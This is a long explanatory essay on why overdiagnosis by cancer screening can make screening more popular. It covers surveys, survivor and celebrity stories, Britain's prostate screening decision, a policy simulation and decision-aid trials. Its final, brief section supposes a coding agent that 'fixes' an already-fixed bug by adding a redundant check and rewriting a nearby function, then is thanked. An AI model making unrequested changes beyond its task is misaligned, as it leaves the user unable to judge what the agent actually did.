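| Group in the 2024 UK survey | Thought screening almost always a good idea |
|---|---|
| Had taken part in cancer screening | 98% |
| Had never been invited | 96% |
| Had chosen not to take part | 82% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 98% |

The youngest group's enthusiasm is the most informative. They are too young for any of the UK's cancer screening programmes, so it is very unlikely to come from their own results.

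An earlier survey had seemed to suggest that taking part in screening makes people keener on it. *Enthusiasm for cancer screening in Great Britain* (Waller, Osborne and Wardle, 2014) reports a 2012 survey of about 2,000 people aged 50 to 80. Among women eligible for breast screening, 95% of those who had attended thought screening was almost always a good idea, compared with 81% of those who hadn't. For bowel screening the figures were 95% and 89%.

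In the 2024 figures, however, the low score came from people who had turned screening down, while people who had never been invited were almost as positive as those who had been screened. Much of the 2012 gap therefore probably arose because people already keen on screening were more likely to attend. Waller and colleagues think the enthusiasm comes from the "lay logic" that it must be better to stop a cancer sooner, an idea people reach without hearing from survivors.

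A Swiss survey of 425 men, most of them over 55, shows how little this enthusiasm can depend on results. The researchers asked them to imagine a PSA programme that overdiagnosed or overtreated 60 men in every 1,000 and prevented no deaths. Of the 259 who answered, 143 (55%) said they would still have the test. The typical participant guessed that real programmes prevent 50 deaths per 1,000 men, while the researchers put the true figure at about 3.

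The researchers found participants through Facebook advertisements, and almost a quarter had already had prostate cancer, so support among Swiss men in general is probably lower than the 55% in this sample. The mix is still useful for comparing men with and without a diagnosis.

Men who had had prostate cancer rated the value of PSA screening to society 0.32 points higher than men who had never had any cancer. Men tested in the past year rated it 0.61 points higher than men who had never been tested, a difference nearly twice as large. Neither difference is a reliable measure of cause and effect, because men who believe in the test are more likely to have it and so more likely to be diagnosed.

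When the researchers asked the men why they would accept a test that saved nobody, the most common reason, given by 26 men, was their own or their family's experience of prostate cancer. Another 23 mentioned the importance of early detection, the same lay logic that Waller and colleagues described. However, a past diagnosis was not a strong predictor of accepting the test.

A diagnosis therefore seems to increase people's support for screening, but probably not by much. Yes-or-no questions may understate the effect. If 93% of people already agree that screening is a good idea, a diagnosis can raise the figure by at most seven points, however strongly patients come to feel. Someone who once vaguely thought screening was sensible, and now believes she would be dead without it, gives the same answer as before. But she may be far more likely to tell her friends about it or to object to proposals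 to cut it back.

A randomised trial of screening could measure the effect properly. Researchers would ask everyone in both groups how strongly they support screening, once at the start and again some years later. Because chance decided who was offered the test, any extra support in the screened group would result from the offer. A trial comparing two tests could also show whether the one that overdiagnosed more won more support. Without evidence like this, the claim that overdiagnosis creates grateful patients is much better supported than the claim that screening would be noticeably less popular without them.

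### Gratitude for knowledge and reassurance

One can accept all this and still think the patients are right to be grateful, because people may value a test for reasons other than living longer. On this view, a programme that gives a million people peace of mind has done them some good even if it saves few of them, and researchers who count only deaths miss that benefit.

People seem to want knowledge about their health for its own sake. In 2012, 49% of Waller and colleagues' sample said they would want a test for an untreatable cancer, as did 65% in the 2024 survey, which covered all adults. *Perceptions about screening for prostate cancer using genetic lifetime risk assessment* describes interviews in which patients had to choose between learning that they had a harmless prostate cancer and not knowing. Most wanted to know, and one said he would like to know what was going on even if he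 could do nothing about it.

This preference is reasonable, and doctors should not tell people they are wrong to have it. It also explains some of the evidence better than the idea that patients feel saved. The people with false positives had no cancer, and the Danish men had not been treated, so neither group had a cure to be thankful for.

However, reassurance doesn't help the defence of overdiagnosis, even if it is the main benefit of screening. It goes mainly to people with normal results, and a test that finds more harmless disease produces fewer normal results. Overdiagnosed people worry instead, as the sleepless Danish man did.

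Some of the reassurance also depends on a mistake. A man who thinks PSA screening prevents 50 deaths per 1,000 will feel much safer after a normal result than the test justifies. But even after seeing the real figures, 84% of the Swiss men rated PSA screening as highly or moderately valuable to society. They may have distrusted the figures, as some apparently did, or thought that preventing three deaths was worth a good deal.

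Knowledge is a stronger defence, because an overdiagnosed patient learns something true about her body. But it may not be what she wanted to know. The women in *Preconceptions influence women’s perceptions of information on breast cancer screening* expected a biopsy to show whether a cancer would progress, which it usually can't. The overdiagnosed patient learns that she has cancer and is likely to infer, wrongly, that it would have harmed her.

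One way to assess her gratitude is to ask whether she would still be grateful if she learned that the tumour was harmless. She could still be glad of the test if she simply likes to know about her health, but not if she is grateful because she thinks the test saved her life. In that case, learning the truth might hurt her as much as it hurt the woman who had felt saved for three years.

Survey respondents are asked about this only in the abstract. Most of the UK sample wanted a test for cancers that grow too slowly to cause problems. But wanting to know about such a cancer is different from wanting surgery for it, and patients who have a test often get both the diagnosis and the surgery. One of the men who had to choose whether to know thought that worrying about things that might never happen would only make you ill. Even he would have had the PSA test if his doctor had advised it, because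 he trusted the doctor.

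## How survivors' stories shape demand, medical practice and policy

In the last link of Raffle and Gray's loop, other people hear about a patient's gratitude and want the test too. There is good evidence that celebrities' stories have this effect, but much less for ordinary patients' stories.

### Friends, family and strangers

Few researchers have followed a story from a patient to the people around her. The closest study is *Comparing narrative and informational videos to increase mammography in low-income African American women* (Kreuter, Holmes and colleagues, 2010), a trial that showed 489 women either a video of breast cancer survivors telling their stories or one that gave similar information without stories. Women who watched the survivors' video liked it more, mentally argued with it less and talked more about breast cancer with their families afterwards.

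Six months later, the two groups were about equally likely to have had a mammogram. The stories seemed to work better among women who hadn't finished high school. In that subgroup, 65% of those who saw the stories had a mammogram, compared with 32% of those who saw the other video, but a difference that appears only in a subgroup may be due to chance. Both videos encouraged mammography, so the trial can't show how a survivor's story compares with balanced statistics.

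Experiments on other medical decisions have had mixed results too. Winterbottom, Bekker and colleagues (2008), in *Does narrative information bias individual's decision making?*, reviewed 17 studies and found that stories changed people's choices in about a third of them. Since 93% of British adults already favour screening, a friend's story may do more to prompt someone to book a test than to change their mind.

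### Celebrities and social media

In May 2005, the singer Kylie Minogue announced that she had breast cancer. *Impact of news of celebrity illness on breast cancer screening* (Chapman, McLeod and colleagues, 2005) examined mammogram bookings in four Australian states. Bookings rose by 40% during the two weeks of heaviest publicity, and doubled among women aged 40 to 69 who had never been screened. The study had no comparison group, but such a large and sudden rise is unlikely to be a coincidence. Minogue was 36, so these older women could learn almost nothing about their own risk from her diagnosis.

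The actor Angelina Jolie had a similar effect in 2013 when she wrote about having her breasts removed because she carried a gene variant that greatly raises the risk of cancer. *Do celebrity endorsements matter?* (Desai and Jena, 2016) found that American women's use of the gene test rose by 64% over the next 15 working days. The share of tested women who had a mastectomy within 60 days fell from 10% to 7%, which suggests that the extra women were at lower risk than those who would have been tested anyway. If publicity for cancer screening also attracts people at lower risk, they have less to gain from being screened but can still be overdiagnosed.

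Celebrities can increase demand for screening without being cancer survivors. Jolie had not had cancer, and the British television personality Jade Goody died of cervical cancer in 2009, aged 27. *The impact of Jade Goody's diagnosis and death on the NHS cervical screening programme* (Lancucki et al., 2012) estimated that more than 400,000 extra women in England attended screening around that time, which suggests that fear, like gratitude, can increase attendance.

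On social media, much of the enthusiasm comes from people with something to sell. *Social Media Posts About Medical Tests With Potential for Overuse* (Nickel and colleagues, 2025) analysed 982 Instagram and TikTok posts about five tests marketed to healthy people, including whole-body MRI scans and blood tests that check for many cancers at once. The accounts had about 194 million followers in total.

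| What the researchers found | Share |
|---|---|
| Posts that mentioned benefits | 87% |
| Posts that mentioned harms | 15% |
| Posts that mentioned overdiagnosis or overuse | 6% |
| Posts with a promotional tone | 84% |
| Account holders with a financial interest | 68% |

About a third of the posts used personal anecdotes. Doctors' posts were more likely than other people's to mention harms and less likely to be promotional. The study measured what people posted, not whether viewers then had the tests, and three of the five tests were for hormones or gut bacteria rather than cancer. Still, someone who learned about these tests only from social media would probably never hear of overdiagnosis.

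### What doctors tell patients

Doctors could correct this impression, but many don't. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* (Piessens, Van den Bruel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 publications on the views of doctors, nurses and screening experts. Few professionals brought up overdiagnosis unprompted. Some saw it as a normal or even useful result of screening, while others considered it a serious harm. Some explained it to patients in detail, but others told them little or nothing.

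The review also cites a study that observed German gynaecologists discussing mammography. When women asked about possible harms, none of the gynaecologists mentioned overdiagnosis. Written material is better, but about one in five decision aids for cancer screening omits overdiagnosis.

The evidence has large gaps. Only three of the studies that Piessens and colleagues found were mainly about overdiagnosis, and none directly tested whether professionals understood it. Professionals who played down overdiagnosis tended to be keener on screening. This may be because they think overdiagnosis is rare, or their enthusiasm for screening may lead them to dismiss the problem.

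None of this shows that patients' stories shaped the doctors' views. Ransohoff and colleagues argued that grateful patients reward a doctor for recommending a test. Years of such thanks probably have some effect on doctors' views, but this is unproven, and Tesser found no studies of what professionals learn about mammography from clinical experience.

Doctors have other reasons to test. Vos and Westgeest (2025), in *Less is more*, point out that some health systems pay doctors for each service, and that fear of being sued encourages them to do more. In screening, a missed cancer can lead to a lawsuit, but overdiagnosis hardly ever will, since the patient can't identify it.

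### Britain's argument over prostate screening

Survivors' stories have reached policymakers in the recent British debate about prostate cancer. Britain has no national screening programme for the disease, but men can ask their doctor for a PSA test. Many survivors therefore found their cancer through a test they had asked for, and some now want the health service to offer it routinely.

In 2024, the charity Prostate Cancer Research delivered a petition with over 135,000 signatures to the prime minister's residence, according to its press release *Public demands end to prostate cancer postcode lottery as national campaign launches* (2024). Well-known people also supported the campaign. The former prime minister Rishi Sunak became an ambassador for the charity and told the BBC that targeted screening could "save countless lives" (*Targeted prostate cancer screening could save countless lives,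 says Sunak*). Henrys's *Wes Streeting urged to approve prostate cancer screening on NHS* reports that more than 120 members of parliament, including Sunak, asked the health secretary for a targeted programme. Another former prime minister, David Cameron, had made a similar call that week when he revealed that he had been treated for the disease.

The decision began with the UK National Screening Committee, the independent body that advises ministers. In November 2025 it proposed screening only men with harmful variants of the BRCA1 or BRCA2 genes, which can raise the risk of cancer. It advised against screening all men, Black men as a group, or men with a family history of cancer.

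The proposal was based on a model of benefits and harms by researchers in Sheffield, which predicted that half of the cancers found in men screened at 60 would be overdiagnosed. The committee thought screening all men would do more harm than good. It said there was too little evidence to know whether this was also true of screening Black men, who are about twice as likely to die of prostate cancer.

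The public then had 12 weeks to comment. The UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for prostate cancer* (2026) gives the results, which the table sorts by type of respondent.

| Respondents | Agreed | Mixed | Disagreed | No direct comment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 23 | 23 | 796 | 53 | 895 |
| Organisations | 8 | 5 | 19 | 7 | 39 |
| Individual experts, mainly clinicians and academics | 10 | 2 | 19 | 9 | 40 |
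| All | 41 | 30 | 834 | 69 | 974 |

Among members of the public who replied to the consultation, 89% disagreed with the proposal, compared with about half of the organisations and experts. These figures show what the committee was hearing, but they don't measure public opinion, because people who reply to consultations tend to have strong views.

Several hundred responses came from people who had had prostate cancer or knew someone who had. Many said that early diagnosis had saved their lives and that the side effects of treatment were worth accepting to survive. Fewer described harm that tests, biopsies or treatment had done to them or their relatives.

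The committee thanked them all but did not treat the stories as evidence that screening works. It observed that media coverage had focused almost exclusively on men diagnosed after a screening test, and that "these individuals support screening because that is how their cancer was found". It said a programme has to be judged by its effects on everyone invited. This is close to the reasoning behind the popularity paradox, though the committee didn't use the term.

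After the consultation, the committee narrowed its recommendation, partly because of a few comments about genetics. It dropped men with BRCA1 variants and required those with BRCA2 variants to also have a family history of certain cancers. Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends prostate cancer screening for men with a BRCA2 gene* (2026) explains that the charity and others had pointed to newer research that consistently linked BRCA2 variants, but not BRCA1 variants, to fast-growing prostate cancer. The 834 objections did not lead the committee to widen the programme.

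Ministers could still have overruled the committee. ADPH's *Prostate cancer all black men aged 45-74 will be offered screening* (2026) mentions suggestions that James Murray, by then the health secretary, might give in to pressure and do so. Instead, the government accepted the recommendation on 2 June 2026. It expects to offer eligible men in England aged 45 to 61 a PSA test every two years from 2027. The health minister Sharon Hodgson told parliament that day that wider screening had not met the test of doing more good than harm (Hodgson, 2026).

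Campaigners did get some of what they wanted. The UK government's *Major expansion of research and treatment for prostate cancer* (2026) announced more than £20 million, most of it for TRANSFORM, a large randomised trial of different ways to screen. If the first stage succeeds, the trial will invite all eligible Black men to the second. The press release quoted an actor whose cancer was found early and a teacher whose father died after a late diagnosis.

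Such stories may not explain the extra money. The committee had itself identified the lack of data on Black men as the main obstacle to a decision about them, which gave the government a scientific reason to pay for the trial even without pressure from campaigners. Hodgson did say, however, that ministers had considered evidence from patient groups.

The campaign continued. In August, the committee confirmed in *The UK NSC's prostate cancer screening model will remain open* (2026) that the Sheffield researchers would maintain their model for three more years and consider new evidence. Ducrocq (2026) reports in *Jeremy Clarkson And Stephen Fry Speak Up On Prostate Cancer* that the two broadcasters and other public figures then asked the next health secretary, Yvette Cooper, to reconsider. David Lammy, who has two brothers with the disease, was deputy prime minister when the government made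 its decision. In November, he became an ambassador for Prostate Cancer Research (2026) and backed wider targeted screening.

The American Cancer Society has reached a different conclusion about the PSA test and now recommends regular testing for men, according to Shroff (2026), in *American Cancer Society Updates Prostate Cancer Screening Guidelines, Recommending Regular PSA Testing*. Experts can disagree about how to weigh a small reduction in deaths against a larger amount of overdiagnosis even if they never hear a patient's story, so the recommendation doesn't mean that American survivors were more persuasive.

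### Campaigners also speak for people diagnosed too late

The popularity paradox can make campaigners sound as if they have misunderstood their own medical history. Their best reply is that they also speak for men who weren't tested in time. The teacher in the government's press release, for example, was the son of a man whose cancer had already spread when doctors found it, rather than a patient grateful for an unnecessary operation. Men like his father can't join a campaign, so their experience is, if anything, underrepresented.

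Campaigners also argue that screening now does less harm. The letter from members of parliament, which the charity published as *MP letter on the Urgent Need for Targeted Prostate Cancer Screening* (2025), says the harms have "largely been engineered out". According to the letter, biopsies are safer, and doctors find fewer low-grade cancers and monitor those they do find instead of treating them. It warns that waiting for the TRANSFORM trial could take more than a decade and lead to more deaths.

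These improvements are real, but "largely" is too strong. The Sheffield model already included an MRI scan before a modern type of biopsy and still predicted a great deal of overdiagnosis. Monitoring spares many men an operation, but they still have the worry of a diagnosis, and some later have treatment they don't need.

Campaigners have a fairer complaint that the model left out Stockholm3, a newer blood test. In *Government Responds to Screening Advice*, Prostate Cancer Research calls for an independent review and for the model to include the test. The committee says it had wanted to include it, but the company that owned the data would not let the committee publish the results. If Stockholm3 finds dangerous cancers with less overdiagnosis, the balance of benefit and harm could change.

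Stories of late diagnosis are as hard to interpret as stories of rescue. A bereaved son can't know whether a test would have saved his father. In the European trial, men invited to screening had 13% fewer deaths from prostate cancer, so an invitation would have prevented about one in eight of the deaths among men who weren't invited. The chance of being saved would be somewhat higher for a man who attended, and perhaps higher still with modern tests. But most of the men who died would probably have died of the disease even if they had been screened.

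In *Prostate Cancer Screening Controversies*, a letter to The ASCO Post, patient advocates Rick Davis and Howard Wolinsky replied to Raghavan's article on the Super Bowl advertisement. They agree that nobody should casually claim that PSA screening saved their life. They have seen men spared an advanced diagnosis, and others pushed into treatment that left them with permanent urinary, sexual or bowel problems. They want selective testing, with each man and his doctor deciding together.

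Davis and Wolinsky accept that screening reduces deaths only modestly, and add that the European trial found 30% less metastatic disease in screened men. They are less careful when they say that failing to use the test widely "consigns many to an early grave". Part of their evidence is that the share of American men whose cancer has already spread at diagnosis rose from about 4% or 5% to at least 8%. Less screening could explain the rise, but so could more sensitive scans that detect smaller metastases.

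They also deny that advocates are passive instruments of drug companies or doctors, and say that many advocates hold their views because of their own experience. There is no reason to doubt this, but overdiagnosed people would be just as sincere, so we can't tell from an advocate's sincerity whether they are right about having been saved.

### Why the size of the effect is unknown

In April 2025 the Dutch Council for Health and Society, which advises the government, published a report whose title translates as *Almost everyone sick*. According to Vos and Westgeest, the report names the popularity paradox as one source of the controversy over screening, referring to the statistical version, which doesn't depend on patients' gratitude. The council concluded that people present the benefits of screening too optimistically and overlook its harms, and it wants more emphasis on preventing disease.

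The report doesn't show how much survivors' stories contribute, and the British case doesn't either, because people campaigned for many other reasons. Some were angry that Black men die of prostate cancer so much more often. Others had lost a relative, or thought that finding cancer early must be better.

Money may also play a part. pharmaphorum's *Rishi Sunak becomes prostate cancer ambassador* notes that Sunak's appointment followed a visit to a company developing a blood test for prostate cancer, though a visit doesn't show that the company influenced him. Companies took different sides in the consultation, with the drug company Bayer opposing the committee's proposal and Beckman Coulter, which makes diagnostic tests, supporting it.

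Patient charities were divided too. Prostate Cancer UK, which helps to fund TRANSFORM, was disappointed by the draft but formally agreed with it. Its statement *Closing the gap* (2026) accepts that there isn't enough evidence to screen all men at risk. A charity can evidently represent many grateful survivors without demanding the widest possible screening programme.

A rough calculation shows how much the paradox might contribute. Suppose 100 men write to the committee because a PSA test found their cancer at around 60. If the model's estimate applies to them, about 50 were overdiagnosed. A test that found only harmful cancers would not have diagnosed those 50, so the number of such letters would fall by about half. But some of the 50 might have written anyway, because a friend had died or because they believed in early detection.

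Nobody has counted how many of the responses came from men whose cancer was found by screening. Even with that number, researchers would need to know how strongly those men would have supported screening without a diagnosis, and whether their letters changed anyone's mind. The letters did not persuade the committee to recommend screening for all men.

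## When the loop grows and what interrupts it

Britain's screening committee kept its recommendation narrow, but American advice on the PSA test has swung back and forth. *Saving lives or harming the healthy?* (Karanfil and Sterman, 2020) traces the changes. In 2008 the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend the test for men under 75. In 2012 it advised against routine testing at any age, and in 2018 it suggested that men aged 55 to 69 decide with their doctors. Patients' gratitude might explain why advice widens, but a narrowing like the one in 2012 needs another explanation.

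Karanfil and Sterman built a simulation in which advice swings like this even though patients' gratitude has no influence. It also shows how a model of screening can count overdiagnosis as success.

### A simulation of screening policy

The simulation follows two quantities that guideline writers can change. The threshold *V* is the PSA level above which a test counts as positive, and it is initially 4. The recommended starting age *R* is initially 50. Lowering either finds more cancer and causes more false alarms.

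Nobody in the simulation knows the best values, so policymakers adjust them according to the reported ratio of harm to benefit. A ratio below 1 means that screening seems to do more good than harm, so they widen it. A ratio above 1 makes them narrow it. For the threshold, the rule is:

dV/dt = (V* − V)/τ, where V* = αV[1 + β(reported ratio − 1)]

Here *V\** is the target, τ is the time policymakers take to move towards it (1.5 years), and β is how strongly they react to the evidence (0.5). The last term, α, is outside pressure, for example from patient groups, and is set to 1, which means no pressure.

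If the reported ratio is 0.8, the target is 10% below the current threshold, and the threshold falls by about 7% a year. If the ratio stayed at 0.8 for 12 years, the threshold would drop from 4 to about 1.8. The starting age follows a similar rule.

Policymakers see the evidence late. Researchers take an average of 12 years to collect and publish results, while the public takes only two years to respond to new advice. This is enough to produce the swings:

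1. At first, screening does more good than harm, so policymakers lower the threshold and the starting age.
2. The wider programme tests more healthy people and causes more false alarms, until harm exceeds benefit.
3. The published evidence still describes the earlier, narrower programme, so policymakers go on widening it.
4. The bad results finally arrive and policymakers narrow the programme. They again go too far, because the evidence now describes a programme that was wider than the current one.

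The disease's prevalence at each age, the test's accuracy at each threshold, and the value of each outcome stay constant throughout the simulated century.

A longer evidence delay or a faster public response makes the first overshoot larger. When Karanfil and Sterman varied the evidence delay from 2 to 18 years, the ratio still reached 1 across much of the range, but beyond a certain delay harm always exceeded benefit. The swings persisted in most runs when they varied both delays together. When policymakers reacted more strongly to the evidence, the overshoot got worse because the evidence was out of date.

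The simulation shows only that delay could have caused the swings in American advice. Karanfil and Sterman claim only a rough match with history, and the real evidence also changed. For example, the European trial's early results made the PSA test look much worse than its later results did. A committee that changed its advice in response might have been learning from the new evidence.

### How the simulation scores harmless cancer

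Every man in the simulation either has the disease or doesn't, with no category for harmless disease. Karanfil and Sterman based the share of men with cancer partly on autopsy studies, which count harmless tumours too. With a starting age of 50, their formula gives the screened population an average age of 64 and a cancer rate of 47%. Since Welch and Black put the lifetime risk of death or metastatic disease from prostate cancer at about 4%, most of these cancers must be harmless.

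Detecting any of them counts as a true positive, with a benefit of 2 and a harm of 0. Missing one counts as a harm of 2. The table compares these scores with those the same man would get if the simulation counted him as healthy.

| Man with a harmless cancer | Score in the simulation | Score if he counted as healthy |
|---|---|---|
| The test finds it | Benefit 2, harm 0 | Benefit 0, harm 1.75 |
| The test misses it | Benefit 0, harm 2 | Benefit 1, harm 0 |

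If a lower threshold finds 100 more harmless cancers, total benefit rises by 200 and total harm falls by 200. With the scores in the last column, benefit would fall by 100 and harm would rise by 175. Even 175 probably understates the harm, because it scores each overdiagnosis as a false alarm, at 1.75, and an overdiagnosed man may have surgery.

Karanfil and Sterman mention overdiagnosis among the possible harms of screening and suggest that later versions of their model could add a category for "indolent" (non-progressing) disease. Without that category, the simulated policymakers narrow screening only because of false alarms, not overdiagnosis. Even when the ratio settles at 1, they screen more widely than they would if they scored harmless cancer correctly.

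The simulation could also represent grateful patients through α. If their campaigning lowered both targets by 10%, α would be 0.9, and policy could settle only where reported harm was about 22% greater than benefit. Karanfil and Sterman treat α as a constant, but a full model of the popularity paradox would need α to keep falling as more people were diagnosed.

### Harm seen late and harm counted as benefit

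Delay and the popularity paradox can both lead to too much screening. With delay, the harm eventually appears in the evidence and pushes policy back toward less screening. In the popularity paradox, people count the harm as a benefit, so it leads to even more screening.

Publishing a programme's results every month instead of every ten years would remove most of the delay, and policy would probably swing less. But if the results were the survival rate or the number of grateful patients, overdiagnosis would make the programme look better every month.

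Measures of screening that are available sooner can be more misleading. Finding harmless disease doesn't lower the death rate in a randomised trial, but that rate can take 20 years to measure. Survival rates and patients' thanks come much sooner, but overdiagnosis inflates both.

### What could interrupt the loop

The main proposals act on different parts of the loop.

| Measure | Link it acts on | Result so far |
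|---|---|---|
| Telling people about overdiagnosis before screening | Patients credit the test, and other people want it | Better understanding, but little change in attendance |
| Monitoring low-risk disease instead of treating it | None directly, but it reduces the harm of overdiagnosis | Fewer people have unnecessary treatment, but they may still credit the test |
| Giving low-risk disease a milder name | Harmless cases count as cured cancers | More realistic survival figures, with an unknown effect on demand |
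| Judging programmes by deaths in screened and unscreened groups | Extra diagnoses look like success and lead to more testing | Some programmes stopped or narrowed, often after many years |

### Telling people before they are screened

Many people have never heard of overdiagnosis. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* cites two British surveys in which 29% and 53% of participants had heard of it. Most health professionals recognize it when a survey mentions it, but in one study that Piessens and colleagues reviewed, only 28% named it unprompted as a harm of prostate screening.

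The best test of telling people about overdiagnosis is an Australian trial of decision aids, which are guides to a medical choice and its likely results. Researchers randomly assigned 879 women aged 48 to 50 to one of two versions. Both covered false positives and the deaths breast screening prevents, but only one explained overdiagnosis. *Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection* reports the results after about three weeks, and *Informing women about overdetection in breast cancer screening* reports them after two years.

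| Result in the Australian trial | Told about overdiagnosis | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate knowledge, three weeks | 29% | 17% |
| Positive attitude to screening, three weeks | 69% | 83% |
| Intended to be screened, three weeks | 74% | 87% |
| Adequate grasp of the concepts, two years | 34% | 20% |
| Had been screened, two years | 55% | 56% |

The information made women less keen on screening at first, but the 13-point gap in intentions was not reflected in their attendance two years later. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Its confidence interval runs from a fall in attendance of about eight percentage points to a rise of about six.

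An Italian trial had a similar result. *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice* (Roberto, Colombo and colleagues, 2020) compared an interactive website with a standard online brochure. Of the women who used the website, 38% could say what overdiagnosis was, compared with 25% of those who had the brochure. Attendance was 84% in the website group and 83% in the brochure group.

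More than 90% of the Italian women already had a positive attitude to screening, and only about one in 20 of those invited to join the trial completed it. On average, the women visited about five of the website's 19 pages, and they spent a median of 30 seconds on the page distinguishing overdiagnosis from false positives. The trial therefore shows what happens when women can easily find the information, which isn't necessarily what they would do if they all understood it.

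*Decision aid on breast cancer screening reduces attendance rate* (Bourmaud, Soler-Michel and colleagues, 2016) reports a large trial that did find lower attendance. French women received either a decision aid or the usual leaflet in the post with their invitations. They didn't know they were in a study, so the trial didn't select for keen volunteers. Attendance was 40.3% with the decision aid and 42.1% with the leaflet.

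That result is weaker evidence than it looks. The decision aid left out recent data on overdiagnosis, so the result can't show how explaining overdiagnosis affects attendance. The researchers also excluded women who had already had a mammogram by the time the invitation reached them, 115 from the decision-aid group and 41 from the other. Counting them all as attending would shrink the gap from 1.9 to 1.3 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

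*Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis* (Halvorsrud, Fowler and colleagues, 2026) combined trials of decision aids for several cancers. The aids clearly improved knowledge, but their effect on attendance was uncertain (odds ratio 0.87, 95% interval 0.67 to 1.13). If half of people would attend without an aid, about 47% would with one, with a plausible range of 40% to 53%.

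The same review found that giving people a fixed appointment, instead of asking them to book one, raised attendance (odds ratio 1.88). An effect of that size would raise attendance from 50% to about 65%. A letter that explains overdiagnosis but also contains an appointment may therefore do more to encourage screening than to discourage it.

### Why knowing often changes so little

Focus groups suggest why the information has so little effect. For *Women’s responses to information about overdiagnosis in the UK breast cancer screening* (2013), Waller, Douglas and colleagues held six groups with 40 women in London. A researcher told the women that one to three of every eight cancers found by screening might grow too slowly to cause problems.

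Many of the women were shocked, and some said they would be angry to learn they had been treated unnecessarily. They thought everyone should be told. But they worried much more about a missed cancer than about an unnecessary operation, and few expected to change their plans. Some suspected the figures were an excuse to cut the programme and save money, and became protective of it.

Many also thought overdiagnosis mattered only once a woman had been diagnosed and had to decide about treatment. This response is natural, but they underestimated how hard it is to refuse treatment. One participant said that if someone tells you that you have cancer, you say "Right, let's do something about it." Waller and colleagues acknowledge that their own phrase "slow-growing cancer" may have led women to think about treatment.

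The size of the risk makes some difference to how women view screening. *Women's views on overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* describes focus groups in Sydney, where 50 women heard several estimates of how common overdiagnosis is. An estimate of 50% made some of them think the decision to be screened needed more care. Estimates of 30% or less had little effect, and the better evidence for women aged 50 to 74 puts the figure at 10% to 25% of screen-detected cancers. Honest information about breast screening may therefore deter few women.

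Information may matter more to decisions about when to start screening. In an American survey of women aged 39 to 49, the share who wanted to delay screening rose from 27.0% to 38.5% after they saw a decision aid, according to HealthDay's *Some Women in Their 40s Prefer to Delay Breast Cancer Screening* (2024). The survey had no comparison group and recorded only preferences. In the Australian trial, a similar change in intentions didn't last.

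Information about overdiagnosis can succeed without changing attendance, because its purpose is to help people choose. A woman can understand overdiagnosis and reasonably decide that a small chance of being saved is worth the risk. In Spain, *Effect of information about the benefits and harms of mammography* counted a choice as informed if a woman knew enough and her intention matched her attitude. Of the women given a decision aid, 23.2% made an informed choice, compared with 0.5% of those given a leaflet that didn't mention harms. But attitudes and intentions were similar in both groups, so the information did little to reduce demand.

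Information might still weaken the loop later by making diagnosed women less certain that screening saved them, but the trials can't show whether it does. About 400 women in the Australian trial were screened within two years. At the British rate of about eight cancers per 1,000 women screened, only about three of them would have been diagnosed.

Some women do decline because of what they know. For *Decisions to decline breast screening and/or breast cancer treatment* (2024), Jeffers, Pilnick and Armstrong interviewed 20 British women who had refused screening, further tests or treatment. Many thought the official information was biased towards attending, and some felt that an appointment they hadn't asked for took the choice away from them.

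Most of the 20 women had health-related jobs, and the researchers had looked for participants in an online group of professionals interested in overdiagnosis. The interviews show that understanding the harms of screening can lead women to decline it, but they don't show how often this would happen among women who don't read medical research.

### Monitoring and milder names

Monitoring separates diagnosis from treatment. Doctors check a low-risk tumour regularly and treat it only if it grows or changes. This can spare an overdiagnosed patient an operation, but the patient is still overdiagnosed and may still credit the test. The Danish men with untreated prostate cancer were still glad to know about it. Monitoring may even increase support for screening, since campaigners can truthfully say that screening now does less harm.

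Monitoring also has a disadvantage in public debate because its failures are easy to see. Two of the women Jeffers and colleagues interviewed had refused a mastectomy for DCIS and asked for monitoring, and both were diagnosed with invasive breast cancer eight or nine years later. The people who know them can see that an earlier mastectomy might have prevented it. Unnecessary mastectomies are harder to use as examples, because nobody can tell which women didn't need one.

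Neither woman regretted her decision. They felt they had been unlucky, and valued the years they had spent without the effects of treatment. Their cases show that someone can accept a bad outcome if she understood the risk when she took it, though two cases can't show how safe monitoring is.

Giving low-risk disease a name without the word "cancer" might make patients less frightened and more willing to wait. It would also remove harmless cases from cancer statistics, as reclassifying some bladder tumours did. But doctors still couldn't tell which patients were overdiagnosed, and the new name could falsely reassure someone whose tumour later becomes dangerous.

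### Judging programmes by deaths

Comparing deaths in screened and unscreened groups influences policymakers rather than patients. Extra diagnoses then no longer count as success, whatever patients believe. Japan ended its neuroblastoma screening programme for lack of evidence that it reduced deaths, even though parents were grateful for it.

But judging a programme by deaths from the disease also leaves out the harm of overdiagnosis. A programme that prevents one death has the same effect on mortality whether it overdiagnoses one person or 100. In the simulation, judging by deaths would cut the benefit of finding a harmless cancer from 2 to 0, but the harm would stay at 0. Policymakers also need an estimate of the extra diagnoses and have to decide how many are acceptable for each death prevented.

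This method doesn't always favour less screening. A committee that relied on the early European results would have underestimated the benefit of the PSA test, so slow evidence can lead to too little screening as well as too much.

### Advice has narrowed despite grateful patients

Screening advice sometimes narrows despite patients' gratitude. The US task force advised against the PSA test in 2012 even though survivors strongly supported it, and in 2009 an American panel recommended starting mammograms at 50 instead of 40.

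Evidence can therefore overcome the pressure created by the popularity paradox, though the result may not last. According to Karanfil and Sterman, concern about the task force's recommendations led to a bill in Congress on its transparency and accountability. The task force later softened its advice on the PSA test. According to CU Anschutz, the university campus behind the American survey, it also widened its advice on mammograms for women in their 40s, whom it had previously told to decide individually with their doctors. The task force may have been responding to pressure, to new evidence or to both.

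Narrower advice also reduces overdiagnosis only if doctors and patients follow it. *Why Clinical Practice Guidelines Shift Over Time* (Karanfil, 2016) argues that evidence often has relatively little effect on what doctors do. The usual American guideline was to consider a biopsy when a man's PSA was above 4, but researchers who model prostate screening assume that doctors in the 1990s acted, on average, at 2.5.

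## Unnecessary fixes by AI systems and what the user can see

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a project's files and runs commands on its own. Suppose a user forwards one a bug report about an online shop that crashes when a customer leaves the date field blank. A colleague fixed the bug last week, but nobody closed the report. The agent adds a second check for blank dates and rewrites a nearby function. The project's tests, which are small programs that check the software's behavior, all pass. The user leaves the date blank, sees no crash and thanks the agent.

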